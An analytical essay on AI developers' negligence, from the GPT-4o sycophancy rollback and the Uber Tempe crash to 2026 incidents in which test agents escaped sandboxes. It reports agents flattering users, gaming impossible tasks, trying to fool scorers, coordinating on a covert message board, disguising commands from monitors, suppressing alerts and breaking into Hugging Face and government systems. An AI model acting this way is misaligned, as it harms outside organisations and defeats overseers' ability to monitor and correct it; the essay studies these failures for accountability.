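On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

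Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of people using the old one. The users trying the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether their unease alone justified holding back the update. It launched the update because users had liked it, and now says that this was the wrong decision.

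The testers' warning was vague. None of them had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. A manager who postponed every launch that made a tester uneasy might never launch anything, so overruling the testers may have been a reasonable mistake.

The lack of a launch test for sycophancy is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. The user reactions behind the decision to launch were also unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and its A/B tests use the same ratings, so users who enjoy flattery would reward it in both training and testing.

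A few days' delay would have been a small loss compared with the possible harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If bad encouragement led even one in a million of them to do something dangerous, that would be 500 people.

OpenAI deserves some credit for reacting quickly. It monitored the update over the weekend, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It also promised to let problems of this kind block future launches, even when the A/B results look good. But the company wrote the account itself, so readers have only its word for how strongly the testers objected.

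### Misuse that anyone could expect

Around the beginning of 2026, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women with requests for Grok, xAI's chatbot, to redraw the women in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of the people in the pictures were children.

xAI first limited image-making on X to paying subscribers, which did nothing for the victims of anyone willing to pay. It later said that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Meanwhile Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the Philippines soon followed. All three restored access within weeks, after assurances about new safeguards.

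The users who asked for these pictures behaved badly, but that does not excuse xAI. An ordinary request was enough to get them, and the misuse of Stable Diffusion had already shown what some people do with an image generator. The precaution can't have been very burdensome, since xAI announced it within a few weeks of the first complaints.

The public does not know whether anyone at xAI considered this misuse before launch. The company either failed to ask an obvious question or decided to take the risk. Which of these happened matters less for judging what xAI did afterwards, because once victims had complained, it knew what Grok was doing. Leaving the feature available to subscribers was then a choice to let some of the misuse continue.

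### The test car in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) carried out the most thorough official investigation of any of these cases, into the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

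The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It also had no way to represent a pedestrian trying to cross outside a crosswalk.

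The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if it was too late to prevent the crash. Preventing the crash therefore depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to prevent the crash.

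The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a failure to address automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely goes wrong. It attributed these failures to the "inadequate safety culture" of Uber's self-driving division. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

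The board does not assign blame, and federal law bars its reports from civil suits for damages, so its report is not a verdict of negligence. But its evidence bears directly on whether Uber took reasonable care. Uber knew that people jaywalk. It trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and operators said they routinely encountered real ones.

Uber had also removed protections that might have saved Herzberg. Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during tests because Volvo's radar and its own might interfere with each other. When the British organisation Thatcham Research re-created the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed down significantly. Uber had also put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, then cut this to one, partly so that it could run more cars. Other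 companies, such as Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019).

A camera filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Nobody at the division worked solely on assessing the risk of its road tests. The head of operations was also the safety manager and had no experience in safety management.

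Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. When testing resumed that December, in Pittsburgh, the cars again carried two people and never went above 25 miles an hour. Uber had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. In a simulation of the crash, Uber's newer software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. That software took months of further work, so it would be unfair to judge the 2018 version against it. But a second person in the car required no new technology, and Uber had used one until five months before she died.

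### What independent ratings can see

Nobody routinely investigates chatbot developers this closely. The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, which grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew about, using whatever weights they thought right. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0.

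| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
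| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparing for extreme risks from future systems that are at least as capable as people. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. The reviewers also criticised xAI for having no procedure for taking worrying test results into account when deciding whether to release a model, and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

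The grades are opinions, and the institute is not neutral, since it campaigns on large-scale risks from AI and drafted the strict-liability bill described earlier. Companies earn credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which a careful company might refuse to do. But a couple of indicators like these could not explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, and the reviewers gave poor marks even to the highest-scoring company.

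A more serious weakness is that companies decide what outsiders see. The institute says that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that doesn't disclose its good ones, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. DeepSeek's F for risk assessment is ambiguous in the same way as the V3.2 system card. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and this was the first time xAI did not answer.

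Staff who leave can reveal what a company would rather not publish. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in February 2026 with warnings about the risks. But a resignation shows only that someone was unhappy, and not everyone is free to explain why. For example, the index criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

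The index also has little information on security, because companies seldom disclose what they spend on protecting their weights from theft. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the three companies with the highest overall grades, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments placed both at or below the third of five levels devised by the RAND Corporation. That may be enough to keep out criminals, but not the best government hackers.

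Another approach is to test the models and ignore what companies say about them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes one such project by the startup Gray Swan. Among other things, Gray Swan measured how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Yet Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it read, so a single grade for a company can hide large differences.

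Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. However, its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a possible conflict of interest when an OpenAI model comes first. Such tests also measure how a model behaves, and a model may behave badly despite its developer's care or behave well by luck.

### Deadlines

A deadline can make a developer careless even if everyone wants to be careful. Managers choose a launch date before testing is finished, then announce it to customers and book advertising. If a test runs late or gives an odd result, the drawbacks of a delay are immediate and easy to measure, while the harm from launching is only possible and may fall on strangers. The team therefore shortens the test or explains away the result.

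The direct evidence for this in AI companies is thin and mostly comes from anonymous staff. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI employees had squeezed safety tests of the original GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful. Its account of the sycophantic update a year later doesn't mention a deadline, so blaming one for that decision would be a guess.

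Aviation provides much firmer evidence that deadlines can compromise safety. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A US House of Representatives committee with access to internal documents concluded in 2020 that pressure to keep to the schedule and control costs had damaged safety. AI companies may well respond to deadlines in the same way, but nobody has yet examined their files as thoroughly.

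### Rivalry

Boeing hurried because Airbus was already selling a competing aircraft. An AI developer that delays a model for more testing likewise loses customers, while much of the benefit goes to people who never pay it. If it expects a rival to release a similar model anyway, it may conclude that the delay would protect nobody. When the rival reasons the same way, each can use the other's expected release to justify not delaying.

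The companies' own statements provide some evidence. The July index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, and that some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. But a company might cite its rivals as a respectable excuse for something it wanted to do anyway. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as weakening before governments have put anything durable in its place.

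A competitor's launch can change a company's priorities within days. Transformer reports that OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in late 2025 after Google released Gemini 3, though this does not show that OpenAI tested anything less carefully as a result.

Security is probably a better example, because it plainly conflicts with speed. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks and restrict what employees can see. The Free Press Journal adds that such measures could slow development. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic admitted that its protections were not enough against the most sophisticated government hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. The owners of the tugs without radios could have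 made a similar comparison with their competitors. Anthropic was honest to publish the weakness, and it says it is investing in a remedy, but its competitors' poor security does not make its own adequate.

### Divided responsibility

In a large organisation, everyone can do their own job properly without anyone being responsible for the result. One team improves a model's memory, for example, while another adjusts its training and a third runs the tests. Each team checks its own part, but nobody is responsible for a fault that appears only when the parts are combined. Someone who notices the fault may have no power to stop the launch, and that decision may be left to a person who sees only a summary.

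OpenAI's sycophantic update fits this description quite well. The company had tested several changes separately, including a new use of customer ratings and better memory, and each looked beneficial. It said in its early assessment that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. Researchers elsewhere in the company were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the launch process didn't include their work.

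The July index also found that it is often unclear who is responsible for calling a halt. It found no clear indication of which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the agreement of top executives. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override it. This is good evidence about how companies are organised but weaker evidence about harm, since an executive who can overrule a safety group may never do so.

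Consequences also go unexamined when each company leaves the job to another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that it remains uncertain whether AI developers or the customers who buy their systems should be accountable. A developer can assume that the customer will test a model for its own purposes, while the customer assumes that the developer has already tested it.

Uber's self-driving car program is the clearest example of divided responsibility leading to a death. Engineers tolerated software that braked late because an operator was there to take over. Managers removed the second operator because a new tablet had simplified the paperwork. Both decisions relied on the remaining operator staying alert for hours, and the program had no safety department to assess whether she would.

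### Small deviations that come to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and called this cause the normalisation of deviance. The designers had never intended hot gas to damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, but it had done so on several earlier flights. Because the shuttle came back safely each time, engineers and managers came to regard some damage as acceptable. The seals failed on the unusually cold morning of Challenger's launch, and seven astronauts died.

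Somebody breaks a rule or drops a precaution for a sensible reason. No harm follows, so the precaution seems unnecessary, and the next person relaxes the new standard a little more. Because nobody adds up the total risk, nobody ever decides to take it.

Uber's record looks similar. By the time of the crash, its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the operators' success in handling jaywalkers may have made the system look safer than it was. The NTSB cites research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring that found people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail. Tens of thousands of uneventful trips would therefore make operators less vigilant and managers more confident.

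When applied to developers of frontier models, this explanation is largely borrowed from other fields. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, but afterwards concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The company may have grown used to abbreviated checks, or it may have misjudged only this update. Determining which would require records of the earlier launches that show which checks staff skipped and whether anyone objected.

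The research on monitoring applies more directly because it concerns human attention rather than a particular machine. After an AI agent behaves well on 10,000 tasks, the engineer supervising it will probably not watch the next one closely. Developers can expect this lapse as confidently as Uber could expect jaywalkers, so a safety plan that depends on a lone supervisor noticing a rare failure is a sign of inattention to consequences.

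## What went wrong in the test incidents of 2026, and was it foreseeable?

In 2026, AI agents from several developers got out of tests and training runs and into other people's computers. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using software tools such as a web browser. Nobody at these companies seems to have intended this, so the question is whether the companies were careless, reckless or merely unlucky. The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, is the best case for judging this because OpenAI published a detailed timeline and let outside researchers read many of the agents' logs.

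### Escapes in the spring

On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations. The earliest breach was in April, so the public learned of it at least three months later. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests and adds that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems.

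OpenAI's problems began in training. According to its technical report of 26 August, an agent received a spreadsheet task on 8 May that required files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so the task was unintentionally impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, but failed. Four days later, another agent, missing a different file, used the same service to leave a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the package service became an unofficial message board.

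By 26 May, agents had found a way through the service to the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. The board stayed in use for another month.

On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and read non-public statistics. OpenAI says the model was looking for answers during an evaluation and saw no personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company discovered the breach in August, while reviewing old training incidents, and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in November, dates the discovery to no later than 12 August, so OpenAI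 knew about the breach for at least four of the twelve weeks before it told the government.

The Australians had apparently not noticed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might never have come to light without the company's email. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

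### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agents off the internet, though they could still use the package service. OpenAI also switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

On 26 June, agents taking this test gained administrator's control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

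The activity went on for another week, until it crashed the service late on 4 July. This time investigators found the break-in. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, closed the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

The next day agents reached the internet again, through a previously unknown flaw, and found a new way to leave each other messages. On 10 July one of them discovered 14 Hugging Face users' login keys in a public dataset and shared them on the board. By the following afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of its system to having administrator access across several others. They downloaded private code and data. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, according to Dubach, who counts 17,613 separate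 actions in its records.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments.

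Impossible tasks were again a large part of the cause. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce a passing answer to any task without doing it. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they got the answer, so they looked for a way to fool the check. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as they know, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

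OpenAI says the agents had a simpler motive: they were looking for solutions online. Which account is right makes no difference to Hugging Face, but it matters for prevention. If the independent researchers are right, moving the answers somewhere safer would probably not have stopped the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose agent was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

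On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to another break-in, this time into the company's own systems. Agents running on a different model had found material left behind by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. While cleaning up, they found Hugging Face login keys among the agents' files. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

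### Other firms and other sites

Meta and Google also had incidents at Irregular, a firm that tests AI models. A model is no safer in a contractor's sandbox than in its developer's, so a developer that sends a model out for testing is still responsible for checking that the sandbox contains it.

In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government sites during the summer, and it paused training of its latest models. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

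The full number of escapes is uncertain. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That count comes from the company's own reports, and the incidents may not all have been attacks on anyone. The complaint also says OpenAI had made only 27 of them public, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng that relays NBC News.

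Other developers may have reported fewer incidents because their agents escaped less often, or because they searched less thoroughly. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records, and its review goes back to November 2025. A company that never searched would have little to report, so ranking developers by the number of incidents they report would be a mistake.

### The missing safeguards

The sandbox relied heavily on one piece of software, the package service. Agents could not contact the internet directly, but they could contact this service, which could. Once they controlled it, too little remained to stop them. Many agents also shared the same login to the service, so at first they could leave each other messages without breaking into anything.

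OpenAI did not have automated monitors reading the agents' reasoning closely enough to catch the attack. It already used such monitors on its internal coding agents but had given research tests less attention. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That estimate comes from the company whose monitoring failed, and the company knew what to look for when it made it. Monitors can also miss things. Wijk and colleagues found that in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents succeeded in disguising which command they were running, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw changed the logs that its monitors read. Even so, a monitor would have needed to catch only a few of the 700 agents to raise the alarm.

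The models also lacked the ordinary instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. After the attack, the company measured how often a model tries to break into the surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that the standard ChatGPT setup could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had a reason to leave the hacking filters off, since it could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do so, but that reason applies much less to an instruction to stay inside the test.

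Finally, the people who responded to alerts needed a quicker way to shut down one type of test everywhere, and a clearer rule about when to do it. Under a rule OpenAI has since written, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The alert on 27 June was true, so such a rule would probably have led to a pause.

### What the precautions would have cost

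Most of these measures required little of OpenAI, which already had the monitoring technology, the instructions and the staff. The agents did need software packages, but OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment altogether after the attack, so it could evidently manage without the service, at least for a while. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customer was waiting for it.

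By contrast, the search for other incidents costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month. Suppose two more weeks of checks before the restart on 7 July would have cost $1 million in wages and delayed research. By Hand's formula, the checks would have been worthwhile if they reduced the chance of a $15 million loss by about seven percentage points. Agents had just seized control of the service that separated them from the internet, so a reduction that large is easy to believe. The $1 million is a guess, and the search covers many incidents besides this one, but the calculation also leaves out Hugging Face's losses.

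Replacing the broken tasks would have taken more work, because it is hard to prove that nobody can exploit a particular flaw. But OpenAI could have partly fixed the problem by setting aside tasks that no model had solved in many attempts, or by giving the agents a way to report that a task appeared impossible.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The test contained impossible tasks, the model was unusually persistent, and messages from other agents drew it away from its assignment. The agents then escaped through flaws OpenAI did not know about. No reasonable developer can fix a particular flaw without knowing about it.

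*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the METR and Redwood investigators, gives some independent support for this. If a specialist in dangerous AI behaviour did not expect hundreds of agents to organise themselves like this, it would be harsh to blame OpenAI's engineers for not expecting it either.

But a developer only has to foresee the general kind of harm, as Choi argues, and here that was a model using its hacking ability to escape. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find security flaws. To rely on this sandbox, OpenAI had to assume that such a model would not find one in the software between it and the internet. The coordination among agents was surprising, but the escape was much less so.

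OpenAI also had general warnings. It has studied for a decade how models cheat at tasks to earn rewards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including defying users, escaping from tests and inventing results. METR published its findings in May, about seven weeks before the attack. URIBurner's summary of those findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, adds that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

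Reports like these would make a competent developer cautious, but 44 incidents across the industry do not show that a particular sandbox is unsafe. The stronger evidence came from OpenAI's own systems.

### One warning after another

People who know the outcome tend to see every early sign as obvious, as the flood experiment showed. It is fairer to take each date in turn and consider only what OpenAI's staff could have known by then.

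The agent that probed the package service on 8 May failed to get through. OpenAI trains models on such a huge scale that a single failed attempt is easy to miss in the logs, so the company can probably be excused for not noticing it.

By the end of May, an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. Somebody should have asked how it had done so and whether other agents could do the same. An inquiry then would probably have uncovered the message board while it was still small. Failing to follow up looks negligent, though a firm judgment would depend on what the team saw and whom it told.

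On 27 June the staff knew that agents in a hacking test were using an internal service to communicate and to move around the network. They may not have known that the agents had already taken control of it. Still, stopping one test run while they checked would have been a minor setback, and OpenAI has offered no convincing reason for letting it continue.

The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to defend. By then investigators had proof that agents had gained administrator access to the service. They took only two days to repair the flaws they had found, and OpenAI then put agents back behind a rebuilt version of the same service. The repairs were real, and the agents needed a new flaw to get out. But agents had beaten the barrier by finding an unknown flaw only eleven days earlier, so a careful developer would have assumed there might be another and waited until it had a second barrier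 or somebody watching closely.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly describes the company's report as a record of several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but the last warning seems to have been clear enough to act on at the time.

It is less clear whether OpenAI was reckless. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after staff had detected the behaviour. Recklessness requires knowingly ignoring a serious risk. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board when they dealt with the July break-in, although responders had seen the board in June.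 If that is true, different people each had part of the knowledge, as with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. That would be a serious organisational failure, better described as negligence than recklessness, though internal messages might contradict OpenAI's account.

The independent investigation cannot settle this. Wijk and colleagues read almost nothing from before 7 July, and their remit excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's repairs. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their account of the agents' behaviour therefore deserves a good deal of trust, but the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes mainly from OpenAI.

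### When everyone makes the same mistake

California has sued OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google lend this response some support. If several capable teams independently fail in similar ways, the problem may be harder than it looks from outside.

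The tugboat owners made the same argument and lost. Hand held that a whole industry can be careless, and similar faults at several firms may show just that. OpenAI's position is in one respect worse than the tugboat owners', because it already had better safeguards, which it used on its public products but left off a more dangerous test.

The order of events matters when comparing the companies. The Hugging Face attack came after a breach by Anthropic in April and OpenAI's Medicare breach in June, so it can't be used to show that either company should have foreseen those breaches. Each breach has to be judged by what its developer knew at the time. Before its first breach, Anthropic may have known little more than the general evidence that agents cheat. Misconfiguring a test can still be negligent, since checking whether a test environment connects to the real internet is neither new nor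 expensive. By the time of the Medicare breach, an OpenAI team had already seen agents reach the internet without permission.

After 21 July, no frontier developer could plausibly call an escape unforeseeable. Anyone who ran a hacking test after that date knew that agents might find unknown flaws, cooperate and attack outsiders. Precautions that a careful company might have overlooked in April had become part of ordinary care. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI said in October it had found that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A developer that relied on the same monitoring after that, without fixing it, would have even less excuse.

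The delay in telling Australia should count as a separate failure. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to understand the facts before it contacted anyone. Waiting a few days to avoid a false alarm is reasonable, but in July the company had contacted Hugging Face on the same day it found the stolen login keys, and comparing notes had solved the case. It could have done the same four weeks later. On 16 September, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, it published a framework promising to err on the side of transparency even when it is unsure how significant an incident is.

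### What the inquiries have found

By December 2026 the inquiries had produced several admissions but, it appears, no official finding of negligence.

US Senator Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, due by 1 October, and chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI agents on 30 September. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley argued for holding developers to the same liability as other manufacturers, while METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

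The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has confirmed that it is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. It does not appear to have announced any conclusions.

OpenAI has conceded the most to Australia's parliamentary inquiry. At its hearing on 6 October, Kwon apologised and said that the company's response "was not good enough". He was referring mainly to the late warning, which is easier to admit than a careless test. Anthropic told the same hearing that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. The government has set up a task force and was considering whether OpenAI had broken Australian law.

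The most direct accusation of negligence is the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have discovered its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's own report instead attributes the discovery to an internal alert and to the company's approach to Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening.

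The complaint contains allegations that no court had ruled on when it was filed. The state's formal claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, so even if it wins, the case might not settle whether OpenAI was negligent. But the lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal messages, which neither METR nor the Australian parliament appears to have seen. Messages from 27 June to 7 July would be the most useful, because they should show who knew about the break-in and why those people thought it was safe to carry on.

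## When have developers stopped their own projects, and on what terms?

After their models broke into other people's computers in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work, although no court or regulator had told them to. Frontier developers had been promising since 2023 to stop if their models became too dangerous, but they had weakened several of those promises by the time the promises mattered.

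### What the companies promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds and judged its own safeguards, and the agreement had no penalties.

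Later that year Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described companies' if-then commitments (if a model can do this, we will do that) as "often relatively vague". Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic soon afterwards, did not think this was a reason to reject them. He argued that companies could develop safety practices the way they develop software, by releasing a rough version and improving it, instead of waiting decades for a mature science of AI risk. He advised critics to watch how often a company revises its framework and whether it answers the questions it left open. This is sensible advice about the details of testing, but it works less well for a promise to halt, because a company has the strongest reason to revise that promise just before it has to keep it.

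Some early frameworks contained fairly definite rules. In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached the highest risk level if it could not reduce the danger. Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Transformer, it will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Its main reason was that when a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It also argued that tests of dangerous abilities are often too inconclusive to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. This second reason is weaker because a developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous needs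 to be more cautious, even though a rule that stopped work after every ambiguous test might stop all development.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made a broader and vaguer promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November 2026, he calls a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he also says he believes that safe AI is possible, and continues, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (quoted in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes safe AI is possible or how he would find out that he was wrong. The objection is fair, since anyone who promises to stop if they change their mind should explain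 what evidence would change it.

OpenAI published its own statement the same day. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post highly critical of both companies, reports that OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. The statement gives no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more specific. It sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

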